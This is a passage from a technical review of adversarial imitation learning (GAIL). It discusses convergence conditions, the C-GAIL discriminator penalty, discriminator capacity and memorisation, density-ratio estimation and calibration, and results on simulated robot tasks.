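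The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps (continuous time). It also assumes that each output has its own weights, which rules out an ordinary network. Finally, the start must be safe, meaning that no stationary point of the function from weights to outputs lies between the start and the solution. In the earlier example where the learner's probability rises to 0.4 and then falls, a start on the first rise is unsafe if the expert's probability is 0.6. Sigmoid outputs avoid this problem because they never change direction.

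The result applies most directly to imitation tasks with a single decision, because in longer tasks the objective is not convex in the separate action probabilities.

Flokas and colleagues also show, in a small Wasserstein example, that training converges with a quadratic penalty on the discriminator's weight and cycles without one. The cycling continued in simulations with sampled data and small discrete steps.

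### The long-run distribution of both networks

With constant step sizes, noise keeps both networks moving even where the dynamics are stable. Cao and Guo (2022), in *SDE approximations of GANs training and its long-run behavior*, model this motion by replacing the discrete steps with a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous movement under a steady drift and random noise. They prove that this equation has a unique invariant distribution, which its solution approaches exponentially fast, under the following conditions.

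- The drift and the noise are bounded and smooth, with bounded derivatives of every order.
- Far from the origin, the drift points inwards with at least some fixed strength.
- The noise has at least some fixed variance in every direction of weight space, at every setting of the weights.

Cao and Guo consider the first condition easy to check for bounded data and smooth activation functions, and they cite weight clipping as a practice consistent with the second. But the gradients in their tanh example vanish for large weights, so the inward drift would have to come from an added penalty or limit. A ridge penalty supplies inward drift, but its force grows with the weights, which violates the condition that the drift is bounded.

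They call the noise condition trivially satisfied, which is too strong. The noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual samples, so it spans at most as many directions as there are samples. A network with a million weights trained on 10,000 samples therefore has directions with no noise. The noise also fades wherever the outputs saturate, because the gradients there are all close to zero.

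The link to actual training is also limited. Cao and Guo prove that the equation stays close to the discrete steps over any fixed period, but the invariant distribution describes what happens after unlimited time. A unique invariant distribution also doesn't mean that training has found a solution. A version of Hsieh and colleagues' first game with bounded drift, noise in both weights and an inward pull far from the origin could satisfy all three conditions, but its weights would still spend most of their time near the circle of radius 1.15.

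Cao and Guo also derive a relation that holds once training has reached its invariant distribution. For simultaneous updates, where θ are the generator's weights, ω the discriminator's and Φ the objective,

E[θ · ∇_θ Φ − ω · ∇_ω Φ] = (η/2B) · E[total variance of the sample gradients].

Every quantity in this relation can be measured during a run. For the single discriminator score with η = 0.1 and B = 1, the left side is the average of z²/4 and the right side is 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125, so z has a variance of 0.05, which matches the earlier calculation. If the two sides differ clearly over a long stretch of plain gradient training, the weights have not yet reached their long-run distribution. Equality doesn't show that D is correct, and the relation does not apply to Adam without changes.

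### C-GAIL's model of training

Luo and colleagues apply control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system to a desired state, to GAIL itself. They treat every value D(s, a) and every action probability π(a|s) as a separate quantity that changes continuously along its gradient. With an output of 1 for the expert, the discriminator follows

dD/dt = p_E/D − p_L/(1 − D),

which is zero exactly at D*. The policy's probabilities change according to each action's advantage under the discriminator's reward plus the entropy term.

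In the desired state, the learner matches the expert and the discriminator outputs D = 1/2 everywhere. Luo and colleagues find that the discriminator would stay in this state but the policy generally would not. The reward there is the same for every action, so only the entropy term drives the policy, pushing it towards more random behaviour. They conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the expert even with unlimited data and capacity. If the entropy weight λ is zero, the desired state is an equilibrium.

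Ho and Ermon's duality theorem implies the same thing, but the shift can be tiny. Suppose a task has one decision and the expert takes one of two actions 90% of the time. With λ = 0.001, the largest value Ho and Ermon used, the equilibrium moves to 89.96%. With λ = 0.1, it moves to about 86%. The entropy term therefore does not explain GAIL's instability in general.

Luo and colleagues next add two control terms. One pushes D towards 1/2 with strength k, and the other cancels the policy's drift at the desired state. They prove that the controlled system converges when it starts near the desired state, but only in a simplified model limited to one step ahead. This model does not require action probabilities to sum to 1. Even with λ = 0 and D = 1/2, its uncontrolled equation would raise the probability of every action at once, which is impossible. The second control term therefore cancels drift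 that comes partly from the simplification.

The second term also depends on the expert's action probabilities, which are what the learner is supposed to find. The practical method, C-GAIL, therefore omits it and only subtracts a penalty from the discriminator's objective, averaged over expert and learner samples:

(k/2) · (D(s, a) − 1/2)².

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step model. If λ is positive, the desired state is still not an equilibrium.

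The penalty makes D a biased estimate of the probability. For a fixed learner and a pair with D* = 0.75, the optimal output falls to 0.745 with k = 0.1, 0.71 with k = 1 and 0.57 with k = 10. The last value gives a density ratio of 1.3 instead of 3. The bias disappears only when the learner matches the expert. The penalty also adds damping, which in the two-action task changes the term z/2 to (1/2 + k/8)z. Each turn of the spiral reduces the distance from the solution to about 20% of its previous value without the penalty, and to about 13% with k = 1.

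### C-GAIL's measured effects

In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues added the penalty to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the version of GAIL with a replay buffer, and tested it on five simulated robots. They used four expert demonstrations in each run and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows the number of updates needed to reach 95% of the return, and the final return with its standard deviation.

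| Task | Updates without penalty | Updates with penalty | Final return without penalty | Final return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 130,000 | 80,000 | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
| Hopper | 510,000 | 60,000 | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | 20,000 | 10,000 | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ant | 920,000 | 340,000 | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| Walker2d | 430,000 | 410,000 | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

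The penalty increases speed by anywhere from almost nothing on Walker2d to more than eightfold on Hopper. It reduces variation more consistently. Luo and colleagues report that the range over which the return oscillated during training fell about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker2d. On Reacher, the return without the penalty kept spiking after it reached the expert's level, and adding the penalty stopped the spikes.

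They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the states visited by the expert and those visited by the learner, which is the average distance needed to move one set of states onto the other. On all five tasks, this distance late in training was less than half as large with the penalty as without it. This is better evidence of imitation than return alone, since different behaviour can earn the same return.

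With the original GAIL, the penalty again reduced variation between runs, and values of k from 0.1 to 10 all helped. Results on five Atari games, with ten seeds each, were more mixed. The average score on Hero rose from 13,942 to 23,913, against an expert's 27,814. On Pong it rose only from −1.7 to 0.3, against the expert's 21, and on Seaquest it fell slightly.

Adding the penalty to DiffAIL, a method with a diffusion-based discriminator, lowered the return on Ant from 5,143 to 4,207. The expert's return was 4,228, so the lower return may reflect closer imitation.

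None of these experiments measured whether D equalled the correct source probability. They also tested only the discriminator's penalty, so they are evidence that more friction helps, but not that the entropy term caused the instability.

### What can be tested on a real run

The step-size conditions are the easiest to check, because the schedule is in the code. Changing the step size can also help distinguish noise from cycling. If D fluctuates around a stable point, halving both networks' step sizes should reduce its standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4 in plain gradient training. If D follows a cycle like the one Hsieh and colleagues constructed, its range would stay almost the same and each cycle would take about twice as many steps. The runs need to be long enough to show several cycles.

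One can test whether the discriminator has kept up with the learner by freezing the learner and continuing to train the discriminator. If the discriminator's loss on new samples clearly falls, it was lagging, and a larger discriminator step or more discriminator updates per round may help. If the loss stays level, the discriminator may have kept up, or it may have reached a poor local minimum.

The eigenvalue condition for local convergence can be tested in principle. The largest eigenvalues can be estimated without writing out the full matrix, but for GAIL this requires second derivatives of the learner's expected reward, and estimates of these from sampled trajectories are noisy. The test is also informative only where the average gradients of both networks are already close to zero.

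Other conditions concern weights that the run never reaches, so no single run can establish that the drift points inwards everywhere far from the origin, or that there are no attracting cycles elsewhere. It is equally hard to tell from a failed run whether the learner's network can represent the expert, because poor optimisation would look the same. Repeating training from different random starts can reveal several end points or cycles, but finding only one does not rule out others.

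## Limited networks, limited data, and how to check the output

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence argument assumes that the discriminator has enough capacity to reach D*. A real discriminator can fail to do so if its inputs omit relevant information, its network cannot represent D*, or it has too few recordings to identify it.

### One half without a match

Suppose an expert and a learner each drive round a ring road with four sections, and the state is the section the car is in. The expert always drives clockwise and the learner always drives anticlockwise. If both start in a random section, each spends a quarter of its time in every section. A discriminator that receives only the state then gets the same distribution of states from both, so its best output is 1/2 everywhere, even though the learner does the opposite of the expert in every state. If the discriminator also received the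 action, it would output 1 for clockwise driving and 0 for anticlockwise driving.

The output of 1/2 is correct given the input, since half of the samples from any section come from the expert. In general, a discriminator that receives only part of each sample can at best estimate the probability that a sample with that part came from the expert. Adding layers or data cannot make up for information missing from the input. Giving the discriminator two successive states would let it tell these two drivers apart, but it would not help with actions that don't affect the next state.

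### What the network can represent

For a discriminator, realizability means that the network can produce the correct score. In the earlier driving example, the steering angles x follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 degrees for the expert and 1 degree for the learner. With equal weights, the correct score is 0.375x² − 0.693. A discriminator with a straight-line score, θx + b, cannot represent this curve. The best line has θ = 0 and b = 0, so the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every angle, even though D* rises with the size of the angle.

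This is because at a score of zero, the slope of the loss in θ is −1/4 times the difference between the expert's average angle and the learner's. Both averages are zero, so the slope is zero, and since the loss is convex, this point is the minimum. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017) prove a general version in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*. If the discriminator can use only weighted sums of fixed features plus a constant, the best generators are exactly those that give every feature the same average as the data. This holds for a family of objectives, so changing the loss within that family does not make the discriminator stricter.

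Adding x² as a feature would let the discriminator distinguish the learner with the smaller standard deviation from the expert. It still couldn't distinguish a learner that steers 2 degrees left half the time and 2 degrees right the other half, because that learner has the expert's average angle (0) and average squared angle (4). Adding x⁴ would fix this, since the average of x⁴ is 48 for the expert and 16 for this learner.

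The last layer of a neural network is also a weighted sum of features, but training can change the features. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a network discriminator as a choice among many linear ones. For 1/2 to be the discriminator's best output, the learner has to match the average of every feature that the earlier layers can produce. This requirement is much stronger than matching a few fixed averages, but still weaker than matching the distribution. *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs* (2018) extends the analysis to generators that are also restricted, as a learner's policy network is. With a linear discriminator and one particular objective, the best generator combines matching averages with maximum likelihood.

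A user can check for this problem by training a larger network, or one with more inputs. If the new network reaches a clearly lower loss on held-out samples, the original was not close to D*. If the loss does not fall, the original may still be far from D*, because both networks may lack the same feature.

### A finite list that no small network can detect

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that a discriminator of limited size cannot distinguish a rich distribution from a long enough list of samples drawn from it. To see why, suppose a discriminator has 1,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible discriminators. For any one of them, the chance that its average output on m random expert samples is off by more than 0.05 is at most 2e^(−0.005m). Over all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ discriminators, these chances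 sum to less than 1 once m exceeds about 1.11 million, so some list of that length gives every discriminator an average within 0.05 of the correct one. A learner that produced only the items on this list could pass as the expert, even if the expert never did the same thing twice.

In the theorem, the required length grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, p, and to 1/ε², where ε is the largest difference that a discriminator can detect. The weights can be any real numbers in a bounded range, but the outputs must change smoothly with them. The objective must also be bounded, so the theorem covers a modified log loss that cannot become infinite. More expert samples do not help the discriminator, because its size limits it.

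Arora and colleagues also show that this can be close to an equilibrium. If each generator can come close to producing any single chosen sample, a mixture of roughly p/ε² generators, ignoring logarithms, can be paired with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, and neither side can gain more than ε by changing. They point out that gradient training may not find such an equilibrium. In control tasks, the learner's actions would also have to lead to the situations on the list, which is most plausible in a deterministic simulator with a fixed set of starting positions.

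Later experiments on images suggest that the effect is real but less extreme than the theorem allows. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) reports that Arora and others estimated the variety of generated images from how often duplicates appear. For example, if half of all batches of 400 images contain a duplicate, the generator has about 115,000 equally likely outputs. They found that the variety grew in proportion to the discriminator's size and was several times the number of training images.

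### A richer class needs more recordings

These results are a reason to use a large discriminator, but a larger discriminator also needs more data. Chen and colleagues quantify this trade-off for GAIL. For a reward network with k layers of width d, their bound on the learner's excess R-distance grows as d√k and shrinks with the square root of the effective number of samples. Widening the network from 10 to 100 units per layer makes the bound ten times larger, so it takes about 100 times as much data to offset the change. A smaller class of reward networks gives a tighter bound, but its R-distance is a weaker measure of how closely the learner matches the expert.

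At the other extreme, a discriminator that can be any function learns nothing useful from a finite sample of continuous data. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a normal distribution and a finite set of samples from it is log 2, the largest possible value. By this measure, even a learner identical to the expert would be as far as possible from the expert's recordings.

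### Memorised samples

Thanh-Tung and colleagues apply the same idea to discriminator training. With continuous data, there is probability 1 that two finite sets of samples share no points, even if both come from the same distribution. A flexible enough discriminator can therefore output 1 on every expert sample and 0 on every learner sample. This gives the lowest possible training loss, even though the correct output is 1/2 when the learner matches the expert.

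The network does not have to be unusually large. Thanh-Tung and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can separate the expert samples from the learner samples if its number of weights is on the order of the number of samples times the number of inputs. For 4,000 expert and 4,000 learner samples with 20 inputs each, that is about 160,000 weights, roughly the number in a network with two hidden layers of 400 units.

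In one test, they trained a small discriminator for 10,000 iterations on samples from two normal distributions, for which they could calculate D*. The trained discriminator looked very different from D*, even with a larger dataset. They compared plots without reporting a numerical error, and concluded that the problem does not depend on the size of the training set. This conclusion is too strong for a network of fixed size, because Arora and colleagues' theorem implies that, for a bounded objective, the training loss approaches the true loss as the number of samples increases, so memorising the samples eventually stops helping.

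When states and actions are discrete, the same pairs recur, which makes the error easier to calculate. If a pair appears k_E times among the expert's samples and k_L times among the learner's, the estimated log ratio has a standard error of about √(1/k_E + 1/k_L). If a pair makes up one in 1,000 of both the expert's and the learner's samples, it appears about ten times in 10,000 samples from each. The standard error is then about 0.45, which corresponds to an error of about 0.11 in the discriminator's output when D* is 1/2.

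GAIL collects new learner samples in every round but reuses the same expert recordings, so the recordings are the only data its discriminator can memorise for long. Taking few discriminator steps per round also limits memorising. Thanh-Tung and colleagues show, with a proof for the linear case, that a discriminator cannot stay at the memorising optimum if both networks have the same learning rate and the number of discriminator steps per round is fixed. A much faster discriminator might stay there. The theory of two-timescale training, however, recommends a faster discriminator because it tracks D* more closely. That theory concerns the expected loss, while a discriminator trained on a few recordings minimises the loss on those recordings.

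Memorising also distorts the learner's training signal. If D's outputs for an expert sample and a learner sample always differ by at least 0.2, its average slope between two such samples 0.01 apart is at least 20, and the slope grows without limit as the samples get closer. Generative adversarial networks pass this slope to the generator, so one such pair can dominate an update. GAIL's policy step uses the reward's value, not its slope, so its learner instead gets a reward that changes abruptly between nearly identical actions.

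### When the two hardly overlap

Early in training, the expert and the learner may rarely do the same thing. This makes classification easy but the density ratio hard to estimate. If the true ratio for an expert sample is 10,000, D* is 0.9999 and the log loss on that sample is 0.0001. If the discriminator instead estimates the ratio at 100 million, the loss falls by less than 0.0001, while AIRL's reward, which is the score, doubles from 9.2 to 18.4.

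Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, it appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 are 20 nats apart when their means differ by 6.3. The divergence between whole trajectories can reach this level even when single steps look alike. In the earlier ASAF example, the log probabilities differed by 0.05 per step, which adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 steps.

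Their simplest test rules out most other explanations. It compared two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The classifier had a single adjustable parameter, one value of which gave exactly the right ratio, and a grid search found the value with the lowest loss. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from correct, and exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly. The two distributions are only about 13 nats apart, so 20 nats is a rough guide, and estimates can fail below it.

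Telescoping replaces the one easy classification with several harder ones. Rhodes and colleagues construct intermediate datasets that lead gradually from the first distribution to the second, for example by taking weighted combinations of random pairs of samples. They train a classifier for each neighbouring pair of datasets and multiply the estimated ratios:

p₀/p₃ = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · (p₂/p₃).

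On the simple test, this gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier did from 100,000. In another test with a known answer, using normal distributions with up to 320 dimensions, a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while telescoping stayed accurate up to 80 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues also modelled images of handwritten digits by estimating the ratio between the images and artificial noise. They measured the fit in bits per dimension, where lower is better. Gaussian noise alone scored 2.01. Correcting it with a single classifier lowered the score only to between 1.96 and 2.01, depending on how it was measured, while telescoping lowered it to between 1.35 and 1.39. With noise from a much better model, which scored 1.12 on its own, both methods reached about 1.09. Telescoping therefore had no advantage when the two distributions were already close,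 as they should be late in imitation training.

One weakness is that each classifier trains on its own pair of datasets, but the final estimate multiplies their ratios at a single point, so all of them must be accurate there. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their tests. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead uses multinomial logistic regression, a classifier with more than two classes. It also notes that reversible transformations of the inputs leave the density ratio unchanged. In imitation learning, a telescoping discriminator would have to update its whole chain of classifiers every time the learner changed.

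Another response is to estimate a bounded ratio. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, divide p by the average of p and q instead of by q. The result lies between 0 and 2, and with equal weights it equals 2D*. They compared the two ratios on pairs of one-dimensional normal distributions with increasingly distant means, using a four-layer network and 1,000 samples from each distribution. The estimate of p/q could fall far below the true value where q was close to zero. Estimates of the bounded ratio also had errors, but they were much more stable.

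Whether this helps in imitation depends on the reward, because a small error in the probability D can produce a large error in the reward. Suppose the expert's distribution is normal with mean 4, the learner's is normal with mean 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At x = 6, the expert's density is about 8.9 million times the learner's. Estimating that ratio as 1,000 gives D = 0.999, which is only 0.001 too low. But GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), would be 6.9 instead of 16.

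### Unequal sample sizes

In principle, a known correction removes the effect of the mixing weight. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, tested how well it works with finite data. They simulated pairs of distributions with known density ratios in 2 and 20 dimensions, using either 5,000 samples from each distribution or 9,000 from one and 1,000 from the other. They trained a standard classifier, AdaBoost, and corrected its output for the sample sizes. They compared this with gradient boosting, which used similar decision trees and a loss that averages the two groups separately. The table gives the mean squared error of the log density ratio, averaged over 50 simulated datasets.

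| Difference between the distributions | Corrected classifier, equal sizes | Corrected classifier, 9 to 1 | Balanced loss, equal sizes | Balanced loss, 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, overall shift | 0.043 | 0.107 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| 2 dimensions, local shift | 0.047 | 0.118 | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| 2 dimensions, local change in spread | 0.121 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.130 |
| 20 dimensions, overall shift | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
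| 20 dimensions, partial shift | 0.070 | 0.173 | 0.057 | 0.097 |
| 20 dimensions, change in spread | 0.137 | 0.264 | 0.128 | 0.210 |

An error of 0.043 means that the estimated ratio is typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.173 means a factor of about 1.5. Both methods did worse with unequal sample sizes, partly because 1,000 samples contain less information than 5,000. But the corrected classifier's error grew more in every case. In 20 dimensions, its error was higher than the other method's by about 0.01 with equal sizes and by 0.05 to 0.08 with unequal ones.

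Awaya and colleagues attribute the extra loss to where training starts. Boosting starts from an output of 1/2 and stops before it has fully minimised the loss, so its outputs remain too close to 1/2. With 1,000 expert samples and 9,000 learner samples, correcting an output of 1/2 for the sample sizes gives a density ratio of 9, so behaviour equally common in both groups looks more typical of the expert than it is. A separate test with only 100 trees, where the starting point matters more, showed the expected bias.

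These experiments used trees, but a neural network that starts with scores near zero and trains only briefly should have a similar bias. Awaya and colleagues give two equivalent remedies for boosting, which are to weight both groups equally or to start from the score that corresponds to a density ratio of 1. For a network trained with the log loss, this score is log(α/(1 − α)). Neither remedy adds information about the smaller group. Awaya and colleagues also warn that poor overlap in high dimensions can make their own method unstable.

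### Stabilisers change the target

Many techniques that make adversarial training more stable also change the function that the discriminator approaches. One of them softens the expert's label from 1 to 0.9. With equal weights, a pair x then contributes

−0.9 p_E log D − (0.1 p_E + p_L) log(1 − D)

to the loss, apart from a constant factor, and the minimum is

D = 0.9 p_E / (p_E + p_L).

When only the expert label is softened, to 0.9, the output cannot exceed 0.9, which caps the score at 2.2. The output is also 0.45 instead of 0.5 when the learner matches the expert. For a pair with a true ratio of 3, the output is 0.675, which the usual conversion turns into a ratio of 2.1. Dividing the output by 0.9 before converting it recovers the true ratio exactly. Softening both labels, to 0.9 and 0.1, gives an output of 0.1 + 0.8D*, where D* is the optimal output with unsoftened labels. This keeps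 the output at 0.5 for a perfect learner but still pulls every other ratio towards 1.

Gradient penalties discourage D from changing quickly as its input changes. Thanh-Tung and colleagues penalise λ times the squared slope of D, averaged along paths between expert and learner samples. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and their means are close together, the correct score is a straight line, and the penalty divides its slope by about 1 + λ/4. With λ = 1, 80% of the slope remains. With λ = 10, 29% remains, so a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.12.

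Thanh-Tung and colleagues describe their penalty, which pushes the discriminator's slope towards 0, as pushing the discriminator towards D*. This is right when the learner is close to the expert, because D* is then nearly flat and a memorising discriminator is not. Earlier in training, the penalty suppresses real differences between the learner and the expert. A common alternative pushes the slope towards 1. Used with the log loss, it prevents the discriminator from settling at 1/2 everywhere, even if the two distributions are identical. Pushing the slope towards 0 only at the samples avoids this problem, but Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that it does not prevent memorising, because the output can still change abruptly between samples.

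Early stopping also leaves outputs too close to 1/2. In the earlier calculation with a single score and a step size of 0.1, the error halved about every 27 steps. A discriminator that starts at 1/2 and stops after 27 steps would output about 0.55 for a pair whose correct value is 0.6. Rare pairs get fewer steps, so their outputs stay closer to 1/2. Early stopping is therefore harder to correct than softened labels, because no single formula applies to every pair.

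With few recordings, these techniques can still bring the output closer to D* overall if they reduce random error by more than the bias they add. But a discriminator that fully minimises the modified loss does not output the correct source probability.

### Recalibrating a discriminator

A discriminator is calibrated if, among all samples to which it gives 0.7, about 70% come from the expert, and likewise for other values. *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (Turner, Hung and colleagues, 2018) tested this for image discriminators. On held-out samples, it added up the differences between the true labels (1 for real, 0 for generated) and the outputs, then divided the sum by the standard deviation it would have if the discriminator were calibrated. For a calibrated discriminator, the result, Z, usually lies between −2 and 2. With 10,000 samples and outputs near 1/2, a Z of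 10 means that the outputs are too low by 0.05 on average.

Over the first 60 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the raw discriminator's Z ranged from −77.57 to 48.98. A calibrated classifier's Z should have stayed within about 3.35 of zero, allowing for 60 tests. Turner and colleagues then used held-out data, such as 10% of the training set, to fit a one-dimensional function that converts the raw score into a probability. After this conversion, Z ranged from −2.91 to 3.60.

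Turner and colleagues also used the discriminator's outputs to select images. Their method draws many images from the generator and accepts or rejects each one according to the discriminator's density ratios. With a perfect discriminator, the accepted images would follow the true distribution. On CIFAR-10, a standard score for image quality and variety rose from 2.88 without selection to 3.11 with the raw discriminator and 3.38 after recalibration. This suggests that recalibration improved the ratios, but they had no true ratios to compare them with.

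A serious weakness of Z is that, with equal numbers of expert and learner samples, it is exactly zero for a discriminator that always outputs 1/2. Turner and colleagues saw this on a collection of faces, where a period of unstable training produced trivially calibrated classifiers. The state-only discriminator on the ring road would also pass this check. Recalibration cannot improve it, because a function of the score alone gives samples with equal scores the same probability.

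Awaya and colleagues tested a related method, which Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe proposed in 2015, against known ratios. It estimates the distribution of the classifier's scores in each group and takes the ratio of the two estimates. This made the error larger in their simulations. With equal sample sizes in two dimensions, it rose from 0.043 to 0.207 for the overall shift and from 0.047 to 1.161 for the local shift. The error of 1.161 excludes infinite estimates, and a numerically stable version that kept every dataset gave 18.5. The largest errors came from extreme scores, where there are few samples. Turner and colleagues' statistic can look good despite such errors, because it sums over all samples and outputs close to 0 or 1 barely affect the total.

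*Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues that selecting images by these ratios depends heavily on an optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee. *The Implicit Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm* (2019) allows for a discriminator that is not optimal and derives a limit on how far the selected samples can be from the target distribution.

### Checks on a frozen learner

Physicists use classifiers in the same way for simulation-based inference. A simulator can generate the results of a particle collision under different theories, but nobody can directly calculate the probability of a particular result. A classifier trained to distinguish results simulated under two theories can estimate the ratio of a result's probabilities under them. Physicists routinely check this estimate because they need the ratio itself and because the simulator supplies new labelled samples from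 two fixed distributions.

Most of their checks also work for imitation if the user freezes the learner. Held-out calibration is the simplest. The held-out set should contain whole recordings, because neighbouring steps from one recording are too similar to be independent tests. It should also use new samples from the frozen learner, not old ones from a replay buffer. Comparing outputs with labels separately at low, medium and high outputs reveals errors that cancel out in Z. However, a discriminator that always outputs 1/2 still passes this check.

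Another check averages the estimated density ratio over the learner's samples. The average should be 1, because

Σ p_L(x) · p_E(x)/p_L(x) = Σ p_E(x) = 1,

provided that the learner sometimes does everything the expert does. Uncorrected softened labels fail this check, since they give an average of 0.82 when the learner matches the expert. An estimate of 1 everywhere passes whether or not it is right. A correct ratio can also fail if the average depends on rare samples. On the earlier route with ten junctions, the untrained learner reaches the last stretch in one attempt out of 1,024, and the ratio there is 1,024. For 500 attempts, there is a 61% chance that none gets there, and the estimated average for that stretch is then 0.

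Retraining the discriminator from different random starts, or on different halves of the recordings, shows which outputs the data determine. If the retrained discriminators give different outputs for the same input, at least some of them are wrong. Matching outputs may still be wrong because the discriminators can share an error. For example, every state-only discriminator on the ring road would output 1/2, and every discriminator that stopped training early would be too close to its starting point.

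Awaya and colleagues tested their method on data with a known answer by splitting 1,641 measurements of gut bacteria at random into two groups, which made the true ratio 1 everywhere. They estimated the ratio with a version of the method that also gives uncertainty intervals, and the 95% interval included 1 for all 411 held-out measurements. A user of GAIL could split the expert's recordings the same way and label one half as the learner's. Discriminator outputs far from 1/2 on held-out recordings would indicate overfitting. A method too insensitive to find any difference would pass this test, so the user should also create a known difference, for example by deleting half of the left turns from one group. The ratio of the intact group to the other should then be twice as high for left turns as for everything else.

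A stricter check is to weight each learner sample by its estimated ratio and train a new classifier to tell the weighted samples from the expert's. If the ratios are right, the new classifier can do no better than chance on held-out data. The new classifier can also receive inputs that the original discriminator lacked. On the ring road, one that received the actions would immediately tell the two drivers apart.

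The main obstacle in imitation is the supply of expert samples. A human expert may provide only a few recordings, and holding some back makes training harder. But in many simulated control tasks, the expert is a trained program, so researchers can generate as many new samples as they need. If the environment is also small enough for them to calculate both occupancy measures, they can compare D with D* directly.

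## Experiments on simulated control tasks

The best-known experiments on simulated control tasks measured the learner's return but did not compare the discriminator D with D*. Return is weak evidence of D's accuracy, because a learner can score well even if D is inaccurate, or badly even if it is exact.

### GAIL's original results

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine tasks. Three were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six were simulated robots, ranging from Reacher, an arm with two controls, to Humanoid, which has 17. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward and gave the learner recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two methods whose rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. The table gives some of the average returns, including those for feature matching,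 one of these two methods.

| Task | Recordings | Random policy | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −282 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not reported | −67.2 |
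| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | not reported | −8.3 |

Ho and Ermon report that GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the robots other than Reacher, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On Humanoid, it reached the expert's level with every number of recordings they tried. On Reacher, behavioural cloning did better than GAIL with 4 and 18 recordings and about as well with 11, and GAIL's average with 4 recordings was worse than a random policy's.

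Two rows show that a return is weak evidence about D. On Hopper, feature matching equalled the expert's return without training a classifier, so a learner doesn't need an accurate D to reach that score. On HalfCheetah, GAIL's return was 377 higher than the expert's, while the standard deviation between runs was only about 100. A learner that reproduced the expert's policy would have had the same average return as the expert, so this learner behaved differently, and D* for it was not 1/2 everywhere.

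### Rewards for staying alive

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state-action pair and trained a learner on Hopper with GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D). Without any demonstrations, the learner reached a return of about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. The reward was 0.69 at every step, and an episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls, so the learner earned more by staying upright. On tasks where falling ends the episode, the return with a constant D is a more informative baseline than a random policy's return.

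The same reward can prevent imitation when the expert finishes quickly. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives an example in which the expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal. Suppose the learner already takes this route, so D is correctly 1/2 for both moves, and D is 0 for the move from the middle back to the start, which only the learner ever tries. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 0.69 = 1.38. Going back once before finishing earns 2.05, because the learner collects the reward for the first move twice. The learner can therefore earn more by ceasing to imitate the expert, even though the discriminator is correct.

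This happens because the usual code gives no reward after an episode ends, so the comparison leaves out the time the expert spends at the goal. Adding an absorbing state, which the task enters when it ends and never leaves, fixes this if the discriminator scores that state too. If D is 1/2 there, the learner receives a reward of 0.69 at every step forever. The expert's route is then worth 69.3 and the detour 68.6, so the learner no longer gains by taking the detour.

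Negative rewards, such as log D, have the opposite bias. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm, using human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The full method learned the tasks quickly. This comparison may not isolate the effect of the absorbing state, because the published algorithm also uses AIRL's reward.

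On the standard simulated robots, with four demonstrations each, the method needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as GAIL. It reused old samples without correcting for their age, so D's target was not the probability that a sample came from the expert rather than from the learner's current behaviour, but the learner still did well.

### Half a million trained agents

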